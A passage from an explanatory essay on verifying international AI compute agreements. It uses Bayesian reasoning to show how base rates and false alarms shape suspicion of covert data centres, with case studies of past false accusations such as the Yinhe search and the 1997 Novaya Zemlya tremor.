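*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, proposes one such set of tools. Devices on the data centre's cables would record the traffic between its computers. To protect commercial secrets, the owner would keep the recordings, and the other country would receive only "hashes", short codes calculated from the recorded data. Later, the other country could pick a random sample of the hashes and require the owner to feed the matching data into a secure system inside the data centre. This system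 would check that the data produced the same hashes, and could rerun parts of the work to see whether the results agreed.

A hash mismatch shows that something has changed, but not what. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash, so a tiny accident looks the same as wholesale forgery. The draft gives three possible causes: an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in the hardware, and an error in how the checking software handled an unusual case.

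Running the work again has a similar weakness, because an honest company could repeat a job exactly as declared and get a different answer. Computers round off the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. AI chips split calculations among many processors, which may not finish in the same order each time. If the checking software allows for small differences, someone has to set the limit, which affects both the false-positive rate and the sensitivity.

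Repeating a failed check would narrow down the causes. If the hash passed on a second attempt with the original data, that would point to a temporary fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, which would be very unlikely to happen twice to the same bit. A software error would probably recur at every data centre with the same version. If the failure persisted at only one site, cheating would become more likely, but so would a faulty machine or a badly installed device.

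According to the draft, such a system would screen millions of pieces of work a day. If honest work failed one check in 100,000, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms daily, or about 3,650 a year. The draft warns that the agreement would collapse if the other country treated every bug as a deliberate violation. But if everyone expected malfunctions, a cheater could blame one, and the checks would deter less. The draft proposes extensive testing before deployment to find the typical false alarms. It also proposes an agreed procedure for deciding between error and malice, but does not work one out.

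No real false-alarm rate is available yet, because many of these technologies, as Baker and colleagues note, have not been built or thoroughly tested.

### Does Beijing's military complex hide an AI data centre?

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a huge military complex south-west of Beijing. According to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*, the report came out on 30 January and relied on US officials and satellite images of a site of about 1,500 acres.

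Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could contain a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). He was giving his personal opinion. He pointed to the site's size, heavy security, signs of underground construction, room for expansion and a nearby lake that could supply cooling water. He acknowledged that there was no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and that his search for it had been preliminary and non-specialist.

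If the site were only a wartime command centre, it would still be large, heavily guarded and partly underground. A former US intelligence official told the Financial Times that its size and partly buried design suggested a replacement for the army's Cold War command centre in the Western Hills, according to Global Construction Review. The evidence is therefore about as probable without a covert AI programme as with one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Better surveys might not help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that methods for detecting underground construction may be unable, on their own, to tell a data centre from anything else.

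Webster adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of such a programme. That would explain why nobody had found any, but it would not make the lack of evidence a reason for suspicion. Suppose there would be no visible sign of a data centre at 70% of sites that hid one and at 95% of sites that didn't. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, and should slightly weaken the suspicion.

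An imagery analyst quoted by Taiwan News saw several possible underground facilities but said that a fuller assessment would need more data. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details. As of December 2026, no public evidence appears to have confirmed or ruled out an AI data centre at the site.

### Did DeepSeek have 50,000 restricted chips?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that month that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls barred it from buying. He offered no public evidence.

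The number may have come from Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who wrote on social media in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, but also the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to be legal to sell to China under the rules of the time. At the end of January 2025, SemiAnalysis explained that only about 10,000 of its estimated 50,000 or so Hoppers were H100s. If the number did come from Patel, his count of all Hoppers had become a count of H100s by the time it reached television, which made it roughly five times too high.

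A model as good as R1 was probably not much more likely with 50,000 H100s than without them, so its quality was weak evidence that DeepSeek had them. A capable company could have built such a model with lawful chips. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model on which R1 was based, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's report could not settle the matter, because DeepSeek was the company under suspicion.

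Later statements conflicted. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. In September DeepSeek stated in *Nature* that it had used 512 H800s to train R1 from V3. It also acknowledged owning some A100s, an older chip that a company could have bought legally before the United States restricted it in 2022. No public inventory appears to show how many restricted chips DeepSeek held in early 2025.

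### When several signals count as one

Suspicion often grows because several signals point the same way. If two signals are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 8, an analyst can multiply the ratios to get 64. A facility that began with a 1% chance of hosting a covert programme would then have a 39% chance.

For two flags to be independent here, innocent facilities with the first flag must be no more likely than other innocent facilities to get the second, and the same must hold among guilty facilities. Heat and electricity use are far from independent, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A cryptocurrency mine flagged for its power consumption will probably be flagged for its temperature too.

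The next table shows how much this matters. As in the opening example, the base rate is 1%, and each method has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

| How the second flag relates to the first | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of a covert programme |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 39% |
| Half of the innocent sites with the first flag also get the second | 12.8 | 11% |
| Every site with the first flag also gets the second | 8 | 7.5% |

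(In the middle row, 80% of the guilty sites with the first flag also get the second.)

News reports can share a cause in the same way. Straight Arrow News, Global Construction Review and Taiwan News all covered the complex near Beijing, but they relied on the Financial Times, so their reports reflect one investigation rather than three. Intelligence agencies can also count one source several times if they exchange reports without saying where the information came from. Prior suspicion can also create agreement, because an analyst who knows that a site is under suspicion may read an ambiguous image as confirmation.

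Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, devices on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They mean that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. False alarms in different layers could still share a cause. A rumour inside a company could reach both a whistleblower and an interviewer, and a software update could disrupt both the cable devices and the chips' own records on the same day.

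Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods can cover each other's weaknesses. This is true of missed programmes, but adding methods can also increase the number of innocent sites under suspicion. If an enforcer used five independent methods, each with a false-positive rate of 10%, and investigated any facility that triggered at least one, it would investigate 41% of innocent facilities. Requiring two or more flags would reduce that to about 8%, but the enforcer would miss more real programmes.

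A useful test is whether one innocent fact would explain every signal. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, would explain a flagged building's heat, power use and cooling towers. But if customs records show AI chips arriving at the building, and an employee who knows nothing about those records reports a secret training run, an innocent explanation would probably require two separate mistakes.

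## How many investigations would find a real programme

In the opening example of 1,000 facilities, fewer than 8% of the flagged sites had a covert programme. That share depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and it changes with each further check.

### The formula

Suppose an enforcer screens *N* facilities, and a share *b* of them host a covert programme. The screen has a sensitivity of *s* and a false-positive rate of *f*. It will flag *N* × *b* × *s* guilty facilities and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* innocent ones. Precision is the guilty share of all these flags:

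precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

*N* cancels out, so the size of the population does not matter once the base rate is known. The resulting formula is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* uses the same formula to find the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer.

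The theorem has a second form that is easier to work with when evidence arrives in stages. It uses odds, which compare guilty facilities with innocent ones, so a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the guilty flags by the innocent flags gives:

odds after the flag = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × *s* ÷ *f*

The first part is the odds before the flag, and *s* ÷ *f* is the likelihood ratio. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. When precision is below about 10%, it is roughly the base rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

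### Ten thousand facilities

In an example with invented numbers, an enforcer screens 10,000 facilities, 5 of which have a covert programme. The screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 guilty sites and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sites that have a programme, is therefore 4.5 out of about 104, or 4.3%.

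The odds form gives the same answer. The odds of a covert programme start at 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90, so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 1,999, or about 1 to 22. A flag makes a covert programme nearly 90 times more probable, but the probability is still only about 4%.

Precision would be 31% with 50 covert programmes and 0.9% with only one. There would be about 100 false flags either way, so it would be hard to infer the number of programmes from the number of flags. The number of false flags would typically vary by about 10 in either direction by chance alone, which is more than the 4.5 flags that five real programmes would add.

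A better screen would help mainly if it flagged fewer innocent sites. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would lift it to 8.3%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.045%, or about one innocent site in 2,200. The 3% rate for cooling towers on smaller American commercial buildings would give a precision of 1.5%.

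The example's sensitivity may also be too high. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judges that some combinations of measures appear able to detect each attempted violation with at least 90% probability. But those combinations include inspections and instruments inside factories, and a first screen from a distance would have neither.

The base rate of 0.05% is within the earlier range of 0.02% to 0.2% for all data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of only about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, so a population of 10,000 would have to include many small sites. If the enforcer knew that all five programmes were among 500 large sites, it could screen only those, and precision would rise to 48%. Screening only large sites would find nothing if the programmes were in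 smaller buildings.

### A second and a third check

An enforcer could gather more evidence before acting on an initial suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest that satellite and infrared images could help find hidden data centres, especially if inspectors can then visit the suspect sites. Before any visit, analysts could study customs and electricity records for each site flagged in the images.

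Suppose this second check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the third, an inspection, has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each check covers only the sites the previous one flagged.

| Check | Sites checked | Real programmes flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 10,000 | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Records | 104 | 4.05 | 2.0 | 67% |
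| Inspection | 6 | 3.85 | 0.02 | 99.5% |

The precision of one check is the base rate for the next. Of the sites that reach the analysts who study the records, 4.3% are guilty, so the analysts should start from that figure. If they started again from 0.05%, they would be ignoring the first flag, and would put the chance of guilt for a site they also flagged at about 2% instead of 67%.

The three checks have likelihood ratios of 90, 45 and 95. Their product is the same in any order, so the order of the checks does not affect the final precision, but it does affect the number of inspections. Starting with the inspections would mean 10,000 visits, whereas starting with the screen leaves about six.

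Gaining this precision means missing more programmes. On average, the first screen misses 0.5 of the five, the records check another 0.45 and the inspection another 0.2, so about 1.2 go undetected. If detection of each programme is independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one is 73%. Requiring every site to fail a fourth check as well would raise precision slightly and miss still more programmes.

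Clearing a site at a late stage also gives less assurance than it seems to. Each of the roughly 98 sites that the records check clears still has about a 0.5% chance of having a covert programme, nine times the original base rate. A site that passes the inspection has about a 9% chance, because it had already failed two checks and the inspectors miss one programme in 20. An enforcer would have good reason to keep watching such a site, though the host government would understandably expect the matter to be closed.

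The enforcer could find the programmes it missed by rechecking the sites it had passed over, if the misses were random. *Errors in visual search* found that people's misses seem almost completely random when the target is clearly visible, but that they tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. A second analyst with the same images would probably also miss well-hidden cooling equipment, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence.

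### If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

The 67% assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but a cryptocurrency mine could mislead both.

Suppose the second check still flags 90% of the real programmes, but also 30% of the innocent sites that reach it. About 30 innocent sites then remain alongside the 4.05 real programmes, so precision is only 12%. The second check's likelihood ratio has fallen from 45 to 3.

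An enforcer that assumed independence would tell ministers that each remaining site probably had a covert programme, when seven out of eight did not. It would also have about 34 sites to inspect instead of the six it expected. If all 34 were in one country, inspecting them within a year would exceed the annual cap of 20 challenge inspections in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The enforcer might notice that something was wrong, because it expected six sites to remain and got 34. But an official who already suspected widespread cheating could mistake the 34 for confirmation, because about 42 sites would remain if there were 50 covert programmes and the checks were independent.

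A fully independent inspection would restore most of the lost precision, raising it from 12% to 93%. If the inspection wrongly flagged 30% of the innocent sites, precision would reach only 30% after all three checks.

### How people misread a flag

Officials would probably overestimate the chance that a single flag points to a real programme, because even experts tend to neglect the base rate when they judge a test result. In a study published in 1982, David Eddy gave American physicians a breast cancer screening problem with a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. The Association for Psychological Science reports that about 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive result at around 75%. The correct answer is just under 8%. Eddy's numbers are almost the same as those in the example of 1,000 facilities.

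Physicians vary widely in how they interpret the same test result. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced doctors how likely a patient with a positive screening test was to have colon cancer, given a base rate of 0.3%, a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The correct answer was about 5%, but the doctors' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. If officials varied as widely, two governments could agree on every fact about a site and still disagree about whether it was probably part of a covert programme.

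Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave another 24 physicians the same problem in "natural frequencies", which are counts of cases that keep the base rate visible. This time 16 found the right answer. For the example of 10,000 facilities, a briefing in natural frequencies might read: "Five facilities hide a programme, and the screen flags four or five of them. It also flags about 100 of the other 9,995." The reader then only has to compare four or five with about 100. It would not be enough to write that the screen flags 90 in every 100 covert sites and 1 in every 100 innocent ones, because those counts leave out how rare covert sites are.

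Other results are less encouraging. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the format may mostly help people who are already comfortable with numbers.

Training may achieve more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists in which 21% could work out the chance of cancer from probabilities, rising to 87% after they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. The paper argues that people can reason in line with Bayes' theorem if they get the information in a suitable form, and that the same technique helps judges and lawyers understand DNA matches. Given the meta-analysis, that seems too optimistic about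 untrained readers, but it is a good reason to train the staff who brief ministers. None of these studies tested officials weighing intelligence reports, where the error rates would be uncertain and nobody would supply the base rate.

### People miss rare targets more often

The calculations so far keep the sensitivity at 90% however rare the programmes are. That may be realistic for software with a fixed threshold, but human searchers' sensitivity changes with how rare their targets are.

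In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures loosely resembling airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They gave 20 young adults a similar task and let half correct their previous answer.

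| Pictures with a tool | Missed, without corrections | Missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When volunteers could correct their answers, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect, but each group had only ten people. Fleck and Mitroff thought rarity was unlikely to explain the cancers that radiologists miss, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and the volunteers had spent less than three seconds.

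A later hospital experiment points the other way. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the patients the radiologists saw had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, though that should have made them less careful, if anything. Satellite analysts also study images slowly, so the hospital experiment is probably a better guide to their work than a task with three-second answers.

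The evidence on extremely rare targets comes from a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches and found that detection fell steeply as items became rarer. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professionals, and the percentages refer to each of 78 kinds of forbidden item, not to forbidden items as a whole. An analyst might similarly find ordinary sites reliably but often miss one unusual kind, such as an underground data centre.

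The extra misses seem to come from caution. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they were about as good as before at telling targets from other things. The effect was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Few experiments used targets rarer than 1%, and the 0.05% in the example is far below that.

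Flagging sites more cautiously usually means fewer false alarms but more misses. A standard model of such decisions assumes that the apparent suspiciousness of guilty and innocent sites follows two overlapping bell curves. In that model, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 70% would also cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%. In the example of 10,000 facilities, the first screen would then flag about 14 sites instead of 104. It would miss 1.5 of the five programmes instead of 0.5, but precision would rise from 4.3% to about 25%, so an enforcer who judged its analysts by how often their flags proved correct would think they had improved.

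The trade-off may be worse in practice. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists' false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could have been due to chance. The radiologists missed more cases in the clinic, but a positive reading there was barely more reliable, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5 compared with 3.3 in the laboratory.

Analysts could also start flagging too many sites. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. Immediate feedback instead made them more cautious. Satellite analysts would seldom learn the truth about the sites they passed over, so it is hard to predict whether they would flag too many or too few. In search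 tasks, withholding feedback has mostly removed the extra caution but has not reliably made people too quick to report a find.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one team tried for the extra misses, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms.

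An enforcer should at least measure sensitivity under working conditions. A test in which half of the images show data centres could badly overstate sensitivity. The enforcer could instead copy the hospital experiment and slip images of known data centres into the analysts' normal work. Known data centres would probably be easier to spot than concealed ones, though.

### "This site is not an average site"

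A government investigating a flagged warehouse may object that a base rate describes thousands of other buildings and is no evidence about this one, which either hides a programme or does not.

A warehouse either hides a programme or does not, but the enforcer does not know which, and a probability describes what the enforcer can infer from its evidence. Anyone who leaves out the base rate still assumes one. An official who hears that the likelihood ratio is 90 and concludes that the warehouse is 99% likely to hide a programme has assumed even odds before the flag, as if 5,000 of the 10,000 facilities were hiding programmes.

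The objection has some force when the enforcer knows something that sets the warehouse apart. If it belongs to a ministry that has hidden computers before, the rate among that ministry's buildings is a better starting point than the rate among all buildings. Evidence about the particular site can also outweigh a low base rate, though the lower the rate, the stronger the evidence has to be. For example, intercepted orders to train an illegal model might be 100,000 times more likely if a programme existed than if it did not, in which case they would raise the probability of a programme from 0.05% to 98%.

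Whether a purely statistical probability, however high, could justify a public accusation is a separate matter, which depends on the standard of proof.

### What a disputed base rate still rules out

Rival governments would probably disagree about the base rate. One might think that there is a single programme among the 10,000 facilities, and another that there are 50. The next table shows what each should conclude about a site that has failed one, two or three independent checks.

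| Programmes among 10,000 facilities | After one check | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 67% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 31% | 95% | 99.9% |

In all three rows, the site is probably innocent after one check. A single flag would make guilt more likely than not only if at least about 110 of the 10,000 facilities hid programmes, and 90% likely only if more than 900 did. A government that treats one flag as near-proof is therefore assuming that hidden programmes are about that common, which it would struggle to defend.

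After three checks, the rows give similar results again, but now the site is almost certainly guilty in all of them. The dispute about the base rate matters most after two checks, when one government would put the chance of guilt at 29% and another at 95%. At that point, it is more practical to get more evidence before arguing further about the base rate.

If the enforcer has to decide without knowing how many programmes exist, it can average its estimates. Giving equal weight to 1, 5 and 50 programmes produces an average of about 19, and a single flag would then imply a 14% chance of guilt. Most of that average comes from the estimate of 50, so most of the argument would be about how much weight that estimate deserves.

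Investigations would also help to settle the dispute. Suppose that the enforcer picks 20 of the sites flagged by the first screen at random, investigates them without missing anything, and finds no programme. The chance of that result would be less than one in a thousand if there were 50 programmes, about 40% if there were five, and over 80% if there were one. Finding nothing in 20 investigations would therefore practically rule out the highest estimate, 50, but it would be quite normal even if the enforcer had a good screen and there were five programmes still to find.

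An error in the false-positive rate can distort the estimate of precision as much as an error in the base rate. If the first screen really flagged 5% of innocent sites instead of 1%, precision with five programmes would be 0.9%, the same as with one programme and a 1% false-positive rate. But an enforcer could measure the false-positive rate, unlike the base rate, before any agreement took effect, by running the screen on a large sample of buildings whose use it already knew.

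## How false accusations erode international support

In the example of 10,000 facilities, the first screen and the records check left about six suspicious sites, of which four had a covert programme and two did not. If the enforcer sent inspectors to all six, they would visit two innocent hosts, whom the enforcer would have falsely accused if it had publicly charged all six without inspecting them.

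### What each mistake costs

| Mistake | Who learns of it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| False flag | The enforcer | Time spent on an innocent site |
| Fruitless inspection | The enforcer and the host | Disclosed secrets, a wasted visit, a less willing host next time |
| False accusation | Everyone | Lost credibility, counter-charges, refused inspections, possibly withdrawal from the agreement |

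The damage from a mistaken suspicion can grow quickly, because an official who leaks a confidential flag to a newspaper can turn it into a public accusation within a day.

An inspection that finds no violation does not always mean that the suspicion was wrong, because the inspectors may have missed something or the host may have moved it. An innocent host could therefore remain under some suspicion even after allowing an inspection.

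The most damaging response to a false accusation would be for the accused government to withdraw from the agreement. Withdrawal would stop all inspections on its territory, so a false accusation about one building could end the enforcer's access to hundreds of others.

Even a careful government would eventually make a false accusation. If it made public charges only when the chance of guilt was 95%, and estimated those chances correctly, one charge in 20 would still be false. After 14 charges, there would be a better than even chance that at least one was false. An agreement meant to last for decades would therefore probably have to survive a false accusation.

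### What else inspectors would see

An inspector who visits a building to look for one thing can't help seeing other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is a main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

Their model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. Greater openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also reveal where the inspected state is weak. For an agreement to hold, detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, and the watching state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than comply. If deterrence needed a 60% chance of detection, for example, but any access that gave more than a 50% chance would make an attack tempting, no level of inspection would meet both requirements.

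In this model, the monitoring state can miss cheating but never detects cheating that isn't there, so an innocent state risks only its secrets. Adding false alarms could change the result in either direction, because more access would help an innocent state clear itself but would also produce more measurements that could falsely indicate cheating.

A state may resist inspections simply because it wants to hide an embarrassment. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it relied on other countries not knowing. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement after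 American officials designed narrower inspections. Inspectors would have access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

AI data centres would be harder to inspect in this way, because the same chips can serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and a banned training run. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, lists what an inspector might need to know to confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, including the number of chips, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what traffic passes between them. From this the inspecting country could work out how quickly its rival could mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. It could also store the data and analyse them again years later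 with better AI, so even an inspection that found nothing wrong could harm the host long afterwards.

### The Yinhe, 1993

In July 1993 a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, left China for the Persian Gulf. American officials believed it was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, two ingredients of poison gas, to Iran. They put the quantity at 24 containers or more, according to the Roanoke Times.

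The United States first tried privately to persuade China to recall the ship. In early August the Chinese government made the dispute public, denied the charge and accused the United States of bullying. An accuser can't count on a suspicion staying confidential once it has told the suspect, because an innocent suspect may gain from publicity.

American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe for weeks while diplomats looked for a Gulf state that would let it dock. Saudi officials then led a search of its 600 containers at the port of Dammam, with American experts taking part, and found neither of the suspected chemicals. The State Department admitted this on 4 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The department said the original information had come from several credible sources but did not identify them, so outsiders cannot judge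 how strong the evidence was.

Some American officials still believed the ship had carried the chemicals and that someone had unloaded or dumped them on the way. That was possible, since nobody had watched the ship continuously. But no search could have disproved it, and other governments had little reason to accept it.

The next day China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. It also used the mistake to attack a separate American charge that it had sold missile parts to Pakistan, over which the United States had recently imposed trade sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that Chinese officials deliberately described the two allegations in the same words. The tactic had some logic, because if the same agencies had produced both claims, an error in one was a reason to look harder at the other, even though the search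 of the Yinhe revealed nothing about missile parts.

The United States expressed regret for the inconvenience but did not apologise. One senior official told the newspaper that it did not matter to him whether the chemicals had been on the ship, as long as other countries noticed that Washington would act. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, feared that the embarrassment would instead make everyone too cautious.

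Searches evidently continued. In January 1994 the Los Angeles Times article *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China* reported a find on another ship, possibly bound for Iraq. China, which had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start of 1993, still ratified it in 1997.

### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997, instruments in northern Europe recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. A year earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Two days after the tremor, the CIA told senior officials that Russia had probably conducted a test. According to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow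 delivered another.

The CIA had reasons for suspicion. Satellite photographs showed equipment going into the ground at the test site, with cables leading to nearby buildings, and one analyst thought the activity looked exactly like the preparations for earlier tests. The tremor had also occurred close to 5 a.m. local time, and past Russian tests had likewise taken place close to the hour. Ringdal (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, recalls that the first analysis at the treaty's prototype data centre allowed for a location on land and found signals similar to an explosion's. Smith, however, reports that the centre's computers placed the tremor at sea within about an hour.

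The specialists who advised the CIA set aside the readings from Russia and Sweden because they distrusted the calibration. They concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Whoever wrote the alert left out this doubt and, by mistake, gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor had been at least 100 km from the test site. A week later the *Washington Times* reported the suspicion anyway. The specialists reversed their view in early September, but the White House and the CIA dropped the claim only in November, after four outside experts had reviewed it. According to the CIA statement that accompanies Smith's reports, the experts found that the tremor was not nuclear and was "almost certainly" unrelated to the activity on the islands. They would not say whether it was an earthquake or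 some other explosion. But Sykes, a seismologist with more than 30 years' experience of the subject, found in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (1997) that the seismic waves fitted an earthquake and not an explosion.

Both original observations were correct, but the events were unrelated. Russia was busy at the site, where it said it was carrying out permitted experiments without a nuclear chain reaction, and there had been a tremor. Such coincidences are not very unlikely. Sykes counts five small earthquakes on or near the islands from 1986 to 1997. If the site had looked suspiciously busy for one month every year, there would have been about a 35% chance that at least one of the five fell in such a month.

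Officials at the US Defense Department had described four of those five earthquakes as suspicious or hard to identify. Detailed study later showed that all five were natural. This is a poor record, though it may also reflect a base rate of zero secret tests.

Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology, RFE/RL (1997) reported, but it ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000, so the accusation probably did not turn it against the agreement. The charge may have done more damage in Washington, though the evidence is weak. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), while his officials were still calling the tremor ambiguous. Sykes suspected that the people who leaked the story wanted to show that nobody could verify the treaty. The Senate rejected it by 51 to 48 in October 1999. However, Bellona, an environmental organisation,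 reported that the debate had revived because the CIA doubted whether it could monitor very small tests, which is a worry about missing violations rather than about false accusations.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri, 1998–99

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Such a plant would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme. The Federation of American Scientists reproduced one claim that the site would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year. The man who made the claim thought the site's elite engineers, electric wiring and water-storage dam proved that it was for reactors. But almost any large underground factory or shelter would need engineers, wiring and water.

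In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones blamed the press reports on intelligence officials who wanted to change American policy. He had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea and had seen on visits there that the country used underground sites for many purposes. He recommended demanding an inspection before drawing any conclusion.

North Korea made the United States negotiate for access to tunnels at Geumchang-ri, a suspected nuclear site. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that twelve hours of talks in November 1998 ended without acceptable terms. The North Koreans said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to open them. In a deal reached in March 1999, the United States agreed to support a potato-growing project. North Korea also received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million,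 according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The Arms Control Association noted that Washington maintained its food aid was purely humanitarian, but other governments could still have concluded that they would profit from charging for access.

In May 1999, fourteen Americans spent three days measuring and filming the tunnels at the site. They found almost all bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. The State Department praised North Korea's cooperation in its report, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). A second visit a year later confirmed the findings.

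The visit showed that the site did not break the agreement at the time, but revealed much less about what North Korea had intended. The State Department's spokesman said that construction had not reached the stage at which he would have expected to see relevant equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). The tunnels would therefore have been empty in May 1999 whether they were for a reactor or for grain. Six months had also passed since the failed talks, and a country hiding something portable, such as AI chips, could have removed it in far less time.

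The United States had raised a concern and asked to inspect, without formally charging North Korea with a violation. This made it easier for both sides to move on when the inspectors found nothing. The American envoy William Perry arrived in North Korea the day after they left, and North Korea agreed to the return visit. The diplomatic damage was slight compared with that caused by the month-long pursuit of the Yinhe.

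### Iraq, 2002–03

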